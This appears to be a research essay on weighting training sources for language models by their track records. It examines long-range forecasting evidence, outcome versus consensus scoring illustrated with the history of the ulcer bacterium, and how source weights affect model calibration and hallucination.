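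The records of three authors show that some thirty-year predictions come true and that people can grade them, at least roughly. They don't show whether a source that is good at claims that resolve quickly is also good at claims that resolve slowly, because very few of the predictions in Arb's data were for less than 30 years ahead. Kurzweil's record covers two horizons. According to Karnofsky, about half of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were at least weakly true, but among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. We would expect this if distant events are harder to predict, but it doesn't show whether a better short-range forecaster would also have done better at the longer range.

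More records of this kind would help, and they may become easier to produce. Arb's study took about eight weeks of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat part of the study on one article by Asimov. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those the same grade as Arb did. However, many old forecasts are too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy's example is a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable".

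### Does short-range skill carry over?

The best evidence on claims that take decades to resolve comes from forecasts about world politics. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that specialists and other well-informed people made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. On which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). On which borders would change, specialists did no better than the others, with 0.097 against 0.092. Errors also grew with time about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

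An advantage visible after five years may last for 25, at least on some subjects. But the study covers only two subjects and a few dozen people, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. It also compares specialists with non-specialists and doesn't test whether the individuals with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores, which a source weight would depend on.

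A more recent tournament gives less reason for confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far, the superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, were about as accurate overall as the experts. They did worse than the experts on AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the results later reached on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%.

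Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. Nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right, so this doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over long periods. But if accurate and inaccurate forecasters make similar estimates, giving the accurate ones more weight will hardly change the combined forecast.

Errors on slow claims also tend to occur together, as they do on elections, so we may learn less from waiting for more claims to resolve than we would if the errors were independent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably affected the accuracy of forecasts made in 2015 on many topics.

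### Substitutes for waiting

A scorer who can't wait needs some other test of who was right. Suppose the test gives the correct verdict with probability r, and its mistakes are unrelated to the source's. A source whose true accuracy is a will then have

measured accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

The gap between two sources' scores is multiplied by 2r − 1. If r is 80%, the Quarterly's score on slow claims falls from 75% to 65%, and the Daily's stays at 50%. The scorer needs about 2.8 times as many claims to tell them apart, but the more accurate source still scores higher.

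This fails if a source makes the same mistakes as the test. With the same r of 80%, a source that always agrees with the test will score 100% despite being right only 80% of the time, while a source that is always right will score 80%. So the value of each substitute depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the consensus.

**Intermediate indicators** are things a scorer can measure early that should move with the final outcome, such as the rust on coated steel after three years. A source that disagrees with the consensus can gain from them because they are measurements, not opinions. However, somebody has to choose the indicator, usually with the help of current theory. Suppose a coating slows rust for five years and then traps water against the steel. If engineers wrongly believe that early rust predicts later rust, the three-year test will reward the newspapers that share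 their belief.

When a source states probabilities, the scorer can also check whether events are happening at the expected rate. If the risk is the same every year, a 40% chance within 20 years implies about a 12% chance within the first five. If 30% of such events have occurred by then, the source's forecasts were probably too low. But many risks rise or fall over time, and newspapers rarely state probabilities.

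The scorer can wait for another team to replicate a scientific finding. Replication is the substitute most likely to reward a source for doubting a mistaken consensus, because the new result can contradict what most scientists believe. The source won't get that credit if the second team repeats a flaw in the first team's method.

One failed replication shouldn't count as a complete refutation. Suppose half of the findings in a field are real, and a replication succeeds 80% of the time for real findings and 5% of the time for false ones. After one failure, the chance that the finding is real is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.475), or 17%. The scorer could use 0.17 as the outcome instead of 0 and update it after further attempts.

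Replication can also be slow. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market in which people bet on which findings would replicate. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the replications took so long that the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. That accuracy is much better than guessing if half of the findings replicated, but if only a quarter did, predicting failure every time would have matched it.

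A scorer could use such prices before the replications are finished. With r at 75%, the gaps between sources would shrink by half if the market's mistakes were unrelated to the sources' mistakes. They may well be related, since traders and science journalists read the same papers. Researchers are also more likely to repeat a short laboratory experiment than a twenty-year study of diet, so a record based on replications still favours sources that are accurate about quick experiments.

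Citations arrive sooner than most replications. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used them to test how well language models judge research. The models received papers and publication records from before a cutoff, usually January 2025, and had no internet access. One task was to predict which of four new papers would get the most citations, and another was to predict which of four ranks a conference would give a paper. The team checked the answers against data from November 2025. With tools to search the records, the best of 11 models predicted the conference rank correctly 34% of the time.

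A developer could borrow this design to score journals or science reporters by checking whether the papers they praised became influential, but influence is a poor measure of truth. Ye and colleagues call citations and awards imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea, partly because they depend on visibility. If a whole field shares a mistake, papers that build on it will cite one another, and the journals that published them will gain weight. An article that refutes a paper also adds to its citation count. Prize committees usually decide before anyone has tested whether a result holds up. The outcomes in *Proof of Time* also arrived within about ten months, so they are weak evidence of whether an idea will last for decades.

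The fastest substitute for waiting is to score each forecast against other people's forecasts. Peer prediction methods do this, with payments designed to make honesty the best policy if everyone else is honest. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a version that works like a market. People give their probabilities one at a time, after seeing all the earlier ones. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast, and when it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome. Most participants are paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the last one, and the final few get a flat fee.

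Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, you change it to 70%, and the market closes at 80%. Your payment is

0.8 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.17

For claims that take decades to resolve, a prediction market can score forecasts against its closing forecast instead of the actual outcome. The justification is that the last forecaster has seen everybody else's forecast and so has the most information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if, among other conditions, everyone starts from the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and has separate evidence. Under these conditions, a dissenter with good evidence would persuade later forecasters. If everyone just repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything.

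Newspapers don't meet these conditions, because they copy one another and start from different beliefs. If thirty newspapers repeat a manufacturer's claim about a coating, the last forecast will probably reflect that claim, and a newspaper that correctly doubted it will score poorly. Srinivasan and colleagues report that experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* is more sceptical and compares a self-resolving market to a bubble, since nothing outside the market gives its prices a value. The replication market paid out on final prices, but it isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because its traders expected to be paid on real results.

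### Leaving slow topics at equal weight

The developer could instead use track records only for topics where claims resolve quickly, and give every source the same weight on the rest. This requires sorting articles by topic, but it avoids assuming that a newspaper that is accurate about politics is also accurate about nutrition.

The harm from weighting sources by their records on quickly resolved claims depends on how far their skill carries over to slow ones. Suppose the Daily and the Quarterly disagree about a yes-or-no question that will take decades to resolve. The developer has weighted each source by its odds of being right on quickly resolved claims, where the Daily was right 80% of the time and the Quarterly 70%. In the simplified case where the model's probability for an answer equals the source's share of the weight, the model assigns 63% to the Daily's answer. With equal weights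 it would assign 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25.

| True accuracy on slow claims | Expected Brier score with fast weights | Change from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Daily 80%, Quarterly 70% | 0.233 | 0.017 better |
| Both 60% | 0.267 | 0.017 worse |
| Daily 50%, Quarterly 75% | 0.333 | 0.083 worse |

Of the three cases, weighting sources by their accuracy on quickly resolved claims helps only when that accuracy carries over fully to claims that take decades. It does as much harm when accuracy doesn't carry over at all, and much more when the sources that do best on quick claims do worst on slow ones. There is too little evidence from long-range forecasting to say which case is most common, so equal weights are the safer default.

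Giving all sources equal weight on slow topics would lose much of the benefit of source weighting, which was supposed to help most with articles that nobody can check yet. Many of those articles are about slow topics. The developer could recover part of the benefit by scoring old claims on these topics in the archives of long-lived newspapers and journals, shrinking the scores strongly toward the average, and by using replications where they exist. A website that started in 2020 would still have the average weight on corrosion until its twenty-year claims began to resolve in 2040.

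## Would sources that were right early but outnumbered lose weight?

Sources that are right years before most others agree with them lose weight if the scorer compares their claims with the consensus of the day, as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust in effect did. If the scorer waits for outcomes instead, they lose no weight and eventually gain some. By then the answer is widely known, so the extra weight can only help with other questions.

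### The bacteria that cause ulcers

In 1979, the pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in a stomach sample in Perth, Australia. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive for long, and blamed ulcers on acid or stress. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes what happened next. In 1982, Warren and his colleague Barry Marshall studied 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers, which form just below the stomach. Australia's society of gastroenterologists turned down Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 59 of 67 submissions. *The Lancet* published the study in 1984. Ten years later, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended treating ulcers with antibiotics.

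Suppose that by 1983 two medical journals, the Gazette and the Review, have each been right on 28 of 40 resolved claims about other digestive diseases. In 1984, the Gazette publishes ten claims that follow from the bacterial theory, such as that antibiotics will stop ulcers from coming back. The Review publishes the ten opposite claims, and the Gazette eventually proves right on all ten. The table shows how this would have affected each journal's weight, using the same shrinkage and log-odds formula and assuming that the 1994 panel settles which claims were right.

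| Year | Event | Gazette, scored against consensus | Review, scored against consensus | Gazette, scored against outcomes | Review, scored against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | The society rejects Marshall's report | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1984 | *The Lancet* publishes the study | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1988 | A trial supports the theory | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1994 | The US panel recommends antibiotics | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

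Scoring claims against the consensus would have given the Gazette less than half the Review's weight for ten years. The Gazette would have recovered in 1994 only if the scorer had regraded old claims. If claims were scored against outcomes instead, the two journals would have had equal weight until 1994.

A scorer might have settled some of the claims sooner. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who still had them. Patients were randomly assigned to treatments, but not to being free of bacteria, so this comparison is weaker than one between treatments. Still, a rule that accepts such trials could have rewarded the Gazette six years before a rule that waits for an official panel. Waiting for a panel is also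 close to judging claims by whether they match the consensus.

Outcome scoring would have given lower scores to earlier supporters of the bacterial theory, sometimes rightly. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) recounts that researchers in the early twentieth century blamed the wrong microbes. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought that infections in the teeth and tonsils spread to the stomach, and recommended surgically removing the infected parts. Others couldn't reproduce the results. A scorer in 1940 would have correctly marked these claims wrong, even though bacteria do cause most ulcers.

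In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, but almost any reasonable resolution rule would have accepted such a large study. A scorer would then have wrongly marked down a journal that had published a small 1940 study reporting spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, and the error would have lasted about thirty years. Scorers therefore need to keep the claims and the evidence behind each grade so that they can change grades later.

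The reward can also be tiny. If the scorer counts the bacterial theory as one claim instead of ten, the Gazette's weight rises only from 0.59 to 0.61 when the theory proves right. Scoring sources against an informed outsider's forecasts fixes much of this. Suppose the outsider gives the theory a 5% chance and the Gazette gives it 60%. If the theory proves right, the Gazette's Brier score is better than the outsider's by 0.95² − 0.40², or 0.74. On a question where the outsider gives even odds, a source can beat the outsider by at most 0.25.

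### When a warning is read as a prediction

Dissenters often say only that something is more likely than others think. Suppose most newspapers give a certain kind of bank a 5% chance of failing within five years, and one newsletter says 30%. In fact, 20% of these banks fail. The expected Brier scores are

newsletter: 0.2 × (1 − 0.30)² + 0.8 × 0.30² = 0.170

newspapers: 0.2 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.183

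The newsletter does better, because 30% is closer to 20% than 5% is. But neither the newsletter nor the newspapers are likely to print a percentage. The newsletter writes that the banks are in danger and the newspapers write that they are sound, so for each bank a careless scorer records a "yes" from the newsletter and a "no" from the newspapers.

| How the scorer reads the claims | Newsletter | Newspapers |
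|---|---|---|
| As probabilities of 30% and 5% | 0.170 | 0.183 |
| As flat assertions of yes and no | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Under the second reading, the newsletter is wrong four times out of five. After 100 such claims, its accuracy with shrinkage would be 33%. Its log-odds would be negative, so it would get a weight of zero and drop out of the training data, even though it is the better forecaster.

Reading the claims correctly removes this error, but the newsletter's advantage is still hard to detect. The difference between the two Brier scores averages 0.0125 per bank, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it takes about 1,000 independent cases for the advantage to equal two standard errors. With the log score, about 220 cases would be enough, because it penalises the newspapers more heavily for giving only 5% to things that happen. The log score is therefore worth considering for finding good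 dissenters on rare events.

Converting prose into probabilities involves guesswork even when the writers are careful. In their 1984 paper, Marshall and Warren wrote that the bacteria "may be an important factor" in ulcers and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Elsewhere in the paper, they expressed a firm belief that the bacteria were related to gastritis and said they were "probably" related to ulcers. If a scorer takes "may be" as 40% and "probably" as 70%, the same paper gets a Brier score of either 0.36 or 0.09 on ulcers. The scorer should at least record the two claims separately, since Marshall and Warren were surer about gastritis than about ulcers.

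### What happens without any weights

Giving sources equal weight doesn't protect a minority view either, because ordinary training favors views that appear in more documents. In Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory mathematics, the 86-million-parameter model assigned correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when they competed with equally common random errors, but correct solutions had no advantage when the errors followed one consistent false rule.

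Krestnikov also trained models of that size on text in which random errors outnumbered correct solutions. This experiment covered a wider set of problems, so the first row is below 59.0%.

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct share if the model only copied frequencies | Correct share measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

Correct solutions became less likely as errors multiplied, but they always did better than their numbers alone would suggest. When Krestnikov looked only at problems where all the solutions had the same length, the advantage was between 7 and 11 percentage points. With four wrong solutions to one correct one, the correct one got 36% and the wrong ones shared the remaining 64%, so the correct answer could still be the most likely single answer.

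A consistent majority did not have this weakness. In a much smaller model, with 3.5 million parameters, Krestnikov compared each correct solution with the one that the false rule gives. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Krestnikov found a similar result with real sentences, after rewriting half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models preferred the true version of a new paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time, even though true and false text were equally common.

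There were exceptions. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the other steps correct, the correct solution got 55.6%. Models also did better when the problems included steps that checked answers across different kinds of mathematics, although Krestnikov measured this only with a cruder test. A false theory may be easier to resist if it conflicts with other things the model has learned. But Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that models resist more complicated false systems more strongly, so a developer can't assume that a mistaken majority will lose because its theory is complicated.

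These models are small and trained mostly on mathematics, but the ulcer literature also contained both kinds of error. Researchers in the 1940s gave scattered explanations, including acid, stress, heredity and even an "ulcer personality", but they consistently neglected bacteria. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. A model trained on those papers with equal weights might have been uncertain about what causes ulcers, but little in its training data would have pointed to bacteria.

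Source weights of a sensible size wouldn't change this much. Suppose there are twenty journals like the Review and one Gazette, all of the same length, and the model's probability for a claim equals the share of total weight held by the sources that support it. The Gazette's view gets 4.8% with equal weights and 2.1% with scoring against the consensus, so being outnumbered twenty to one hurts a lone dissenter more than consensus scoring does. After 1994, outcome scoring gives the Gazette's view 10.5% on the next question where it disagrees with the other twenty.

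### Reputation and repetition

A developer who lacks track records might ask a language model which sites are reliable. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, tested this on 2,302 English-language news sites that NewsGuard's journalists had rated. The three models, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. All three called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable substantially more often than they did reliable centre or left-leaning sites.

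The models seem to have relied partly on reputation. They normally saw the text of each site's homepage, but when Loru and colleagues gave two of them only the web address, those models' ratings matched NewsGuard's almost as well. Weights based on such ratings could therefore penalise an outlet for its politics before anyone had checked its claims. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. NewsGuard's ratings are also human judgements, so we can't tell from the study whether the models or the journalists were closer to the truth about a particular site.

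Another study, *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), suggests that models treat repetition as evidence. Small language models read news articles and forecast the answers to 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. The researchers added invented articles that all pointed to the same answer. For one model, a single invented article moved the forecast probability by 13 percentage points on average, and ten moved it by 27. Attributing the articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure site made almost no difference. Five balanced articles on the same subject moved that model's forecast by only about 4 points.

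These models read the articles just before answering, so the result doesn't show what repetition does during training. But a mistaken majority also repeats its claims many times, even with no intent to deceive. If twenty newspapers reprint a ministry's promise about a bridge and one doubts it, a model like this would probably follow the twenty. Lu and Zhang also had the model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median. This improved its Brier score on unaltered news from 0.250 to 0.222 and reduced the effect of five invented articles by more than a third. Taking the median doesn't help a dissenting source, though, when most of the articles share the same mistake.

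### Can a developer protect good dissenters?

One idea is to weight each source by its marginal contribution, which is how much worse the combined forecast would be without it. If nine newspapers say 5% and the newsletter says 30% for events that happen 20% of the time, the average forecast is 7.5%, with an expected Brier score of 0.176. Without the newsletter, the average falls to 5% and the score worsens to 0.183. Without one of the newspapers, the average rises to 7.8% and the score improves very slightly. The newsletter is therefore the only source with a positive contribution.

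This rewards sources for knowing something that the others don't, but it can also reward nonsense. Suppose a second newsletter replaces the first and says 90% for every bank. Its own Brier score is very poor, at 0.65. Yet the average of the ten forecasts becomes 13.5%, which is closer to 20%, and the combined score improves to 0.164. By this measure, the second newsletter contributes more than the more sensible first one, because its large overestimate offsets the newspapers' shared underestimate. A language model trained on its articles would also learn its bad arguments. A developer could avoid this by crediting contributions only from sources whose own scores are reasonable.

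Copies cause the opposite problem. If forty newspapers print the same accurate agency report, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each appears worthless unless the developer treats them as a group. Measuring marginal contribution also requires known outcomes, so it couldn't have helped the Gazette before somebody settled the question.

The "surprisingly popular" method doesn't need outcomes. People give their answer and estimate the share of others who will agree with it, and the method picks the answer that is more common than they predicted. Suppose 20 of 100 stomach specialists think bacteria cause ulcers. The other 80 expect 5% of their colleagues to say so, and the 20, who know they are unusual, expect 15%. The average prediction is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%, but the actual figure is 20%, so the method picks bacteria. The reasoning is that people with special knowledge usually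 know the common view too, while people who hold the common view don't know how many others have seen the new evidence.

The method would probably have failed in 1983, when the theory that bacteria cause ulcers had hardly any supporters. If 2 specialists in 1,000 believed it, and the rest had heard of them and guessed 1%, the theory would have been less popular than predicted, and the method would have rejected it. The method can also favour cranks. If 3% of people think electricity pylons cause ulcers and everyone expects 1%, that answer wins. Peer prediction can fail for a similar reason, since it too uses other people's opinions in place of the outcome. Another problem is that the method needs sources to predict how many others will agree with them, and newspapers rarely do. A developer might estimate this from phrases such as "contrary to what most doctors believe", but nobody appears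 to have tried it for source weights.

A minimum weight is much simpler. If no source can fall below half the normal weight, a dissenting source with a low accuracy score stays in the training data, and the model can still learn what it argued. However, bad sources stay too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally large sites are very inaccurate. They supply 10% of the text with equal weights, 5.3% with a minimum of one half, and none if the developer removes them. Keeping them seems reasonable if they argue for mistaken views, but not if they are fake shops or phishing pages, which the developer should remove anyway.

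### Does a community need disagreement?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives a more general reason to protect minority views. In his computer simulations, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each uses the method that looks better so far, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. When everyone heard everyone else's results, an early run of bad luck could turn the whole group against the better method, and nobody tested it again. Groups that shared less information found the better method more often.

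Zollman wants disagreement to last long enough for people to test both ideas properly, but not forever. When the simulated scientists heard few results and also held very strong opinions from the start, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) later narrowed the argument, finding that sharing less helps only when learning is especially difficult, with few researchers, little data at a time and two theories that work almost equally well. In Zollman's main historical example, Palmer's study supposedly persuaded a divided field to abandon the bacterial theory of ulcers. But if only four of 162 papers from the preceding decade mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, the field had already largely abandoned the theory. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't show harm from sharing too much information, and they doubt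 that historians will easily find a better one.

The argument also applies only partly to language models. In the simulations, a theory does worse because people stop doing the experiments that could support it. Giving a source a low weight doesn't directly stop researchers from doing experiments. It could do so indirectly if researchers or funders asked the model which ideas were worth pursuing, and the risk would be greater if every developer used the same weights. Developers who choose their own resolution rules and starting records would make different mistakes, which would preserve some disagreement with little downside.

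### Most lone dissenters are wrong

Famous cases like this one make dissent look more reliable than it is, because people retell the stories of dissenters who were right. Suppose that 1,000 people each reject the consensus on some question, and 20 of them are right. If history books describe all 20 but only 10 of those who were wrong, two thirds of the dissenters in the books will have been right, compared with 2% of all 1,000. Radomski and colleagues call prematurely rejected theories "quite rare" and name three prominent examples: the bacterial theory of ulcers, Mendel's genetics and Wegener's theory of continental drift. They say that when a good theory meets early resistance, the field usually stays divided.

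Dissenters therefore shouldn't get extra weight just for dissenting. A dissenter gets a lower (better) expected Brier score than the consensus only if the true frequency is closer to the dissenter's probability than to the consensus's. If the 1,000 dissenters give their theories a 60% chance on average and the consensus gives 5%, more than 32.5% of the theories would have to be true for the dissenters to score better. If only 2% were true, dissenters who all say 60% would have an average Brier score of 0.356, against 0.021 for the consensus.

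A better policy is to leave unresolved dissent out of the record and give dissenters credit for the parts of their theories that people can check soon. In 1984, Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, which was early evidence for the claim he and Warren had stated most firmly. It wasn't evidence about ulcers, because he took antibiotics before one could form. A scorer could have given the Gazette some credit for its claims about gastritis while keeping those about ulcers open.

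The same policy would apply to people who now reject the bacterial theory. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* argues that the bacteria accompany ulcers without causing them. It criticizes an unexamined consensus, as supporters of the bacterial theory could have done in 1984. A quality classifier could not easily distinguish the two positions by their writing. The bacterial theory has the advantage because trials confirmed its prediction that killing the bacteria would cure ulcers. If the new theory also makes predictions that differ from the accepted view, a scorer can record them now and change the source's weight when the results arrive.

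## Would source weighting make a model better calibrated?

Source weighting could make a model right more often without making it better calibrated. Someone who asks whether the next bridge will open on time needs both the right answer and a probability they can rely on.

### Accuracy and calibration

A standard formula splits the Brier score into parts that reflect these two qualities. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k contains a share sₖ of the forecasts, with a stated probability pₖ and an observed frequency oₖ, and ō is the frequency over all the forecasts. Then

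Brier score = Σ sₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ sₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate claims that come true from claims that don't. It has a minus sign because better discrimination lowers the score. The last term depends only on the claims.

Suppose three models judge the same yes-or-no claims, half of which are true, and each model favours "yes" half the time.

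| Model | Probability it gives its favoured answer | How often that answer is right | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| C | 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Model C is right most often and has the best Brier score, but it is as badly calibrated as model A. Its developer could fix the calibration by replacing every 100% with 80% and every 0% with 20%, which would cut the Brier score to 0.16. Model B is already calibrated, so only better information about the claims could improve its score.

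### What a model learns from weighted text

Pretraining tends to produce probabilities calibrated to the frequencies of the training text. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model gave a whole class of texts too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so training should remove the error. With source weights, the model matches the frequencies of the weighted text, which may differ from the chance that a claim is true.

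Suppose the Herald is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims and the Courier on 60%, their mistakes are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The two newspapers disagree on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%, of the claims. When they disagree, the Herald is right with probability 0.36 / 0.42, or 85.7%. A model that copies the frequencies of equally weighted text assigns the Herald's answer a probability of 50%. Weighting each newspaper by the log-odds of its accuracy (2.20 for the Herald and 0.41 for the Courier) raises this to 84.4%, close to the correct 85.7%.

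The papers agree on the other 58% of the claims, and their shared answer is right with probability 0.54 / 0.58, or 93.1%. But the model assigns that answer a probability of 100% however the papers are weighted, because the training text contains no other answer.

| Training text | Shared answer when the papers agree | Herald's answer when they disagree | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
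| Equal weights | 100% | 50% | 4.0 points | 0.145 |
| Log-odds weights | 100% | 84.4% | 4.5 points | 0.091 |
| Correct probabilities | 93.1% | 85.7% | 0 | 0.089 |

The weights close about 95% of the gap between the equally weighted model's Brier score and the best possible one. All of that gain comes from discrimination. The equally weighted model gives every disputed claim 50%, which is uninformative but calibrated, since half of the disputed claims are true. The weights make the calibration error slightly worse, because the weighted model's 84.4% is a little too low. Performance weights in Cooke's Classical Model had a similar effect, making forecasts more informative but somewhat reducing their statistical accuracy.

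The overconfidence on agreed claims can be much worse than 7 points. If both papers were right only 60% of the time, their shared answer would be right 69% of the time, but the model would still give that answer a probability of 100%. If the Courier copied the Herald, their agreement would add no evidence.

Real models are probably less extreme, because they don't learn each claim in isolation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model could learn to doubt a text. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of the event mentions as certainly false. Two such mentions came from the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. After one false statement in a text, the next may therefore be more likely to be false too, and a model can lower its loss by keeping track of whether earlier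 statements were false.

Small transformers trained on artificial sequences with this property learned an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones. The models were less confident about the second statement in a sequence when the first was false. But "true" in these experiments meant only the most frequent answer in the training data.

In one variant, the researchers trained the model only on true sequences and let it adjust what it paid attention to. It learned to ignore the earlier statement and failed to handle false sequences. This is weak evidence from a very simple model, but it suggests that bad sources shouldn't be given a weight of zero, because a model may need some unreliable text to learn what unreliable text looks like.

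Ordinary pretrained models also appear better calibrated in tests than the example of the two papers suggests. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

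However, the questions were trivia and mathematics problems, on which most text is presumably correct. The theory behind the result also assumes that the correct answers follow the distribution the model trained on. For a bridge that hasn't opened, the training text contains newspapers' predictions, but the correct answer depends on later events. Good calibration on these questions therefore doesn't show that a model will be calibrated on open claims.

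### Does more accurate text reduce false statements?

Training on more accurate text can make a model less accurate if the facts are unfamiliar to it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters, which wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. One group of models trained on Wikipedia text. Another trained on text that the models had written themselves, with the claims that a probe predicted were false removed. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.

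The share of correct claims in the Mistral model's biographies rose from 29.6% to 54.9% after training on Wikipedia text, and to 76.6% after training on the filtered text. The filtered text gave the best or joint-best results in every comparison, although it contained more errors than Wikipedia. Training on accurate text reduced the share of correct claims in Llama 2's plot summaries from 47.4% to 25.8%. The likely reason is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make claims about things it knows little about.

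Some of the improvement came from the models saying less. The Mistral model's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to write 29% of them, up from 1%. The study also measured the share of claims that were correct, not whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. It tested fine-tuning, when a model already has most of its knowledge. During pretraining, a model is supposed to learn unfamiliar facts, so the result doesn't count directly against source weights. But it does suggest that developers shouldn't save the most accurate specialist sources for a short final stage of training.

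Even perfectly accurate text would leave some false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model hallucinates, meaning that it produces plausible false statements. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − miscalibration − small terms

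Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to birthdays it hasn't seen. But each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model can't tell them apart, so nearly all of that probability goes to false birthdays.

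The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so choosing better sources can't remove this kind of hallucination. The limit applies to models built to match their training text, and a model that answers "I don't know" can avoid it.

The theorem also defines truth narrowly. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. If the training text came from the Courier, its false report that the bridge would open before the end of 2022 would count as a fact, and a model that repeated it wouldn't be hallucinating. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether the Herald deserves more weight than the Courier.

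Das and Srivastava also asked whether a model could stop hallucinating by giving up calibration. They found that hallucination depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data. If it gives them a substantial share, some hallucination is almost certain, whether or not the model is calibrated.

Giving some text extra weight can reduce hallucination even if the text isn't more accurate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) fine-tuned small models on invented biographies. In one run, they trained the T5-small model normally for the first two thirds of training, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. The model's errors on direct questions stopped falling, though they would have kept falling slowly without the repetition. The researchers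 think the model moved probability towards statements it had learned well and away from uncertain ones.

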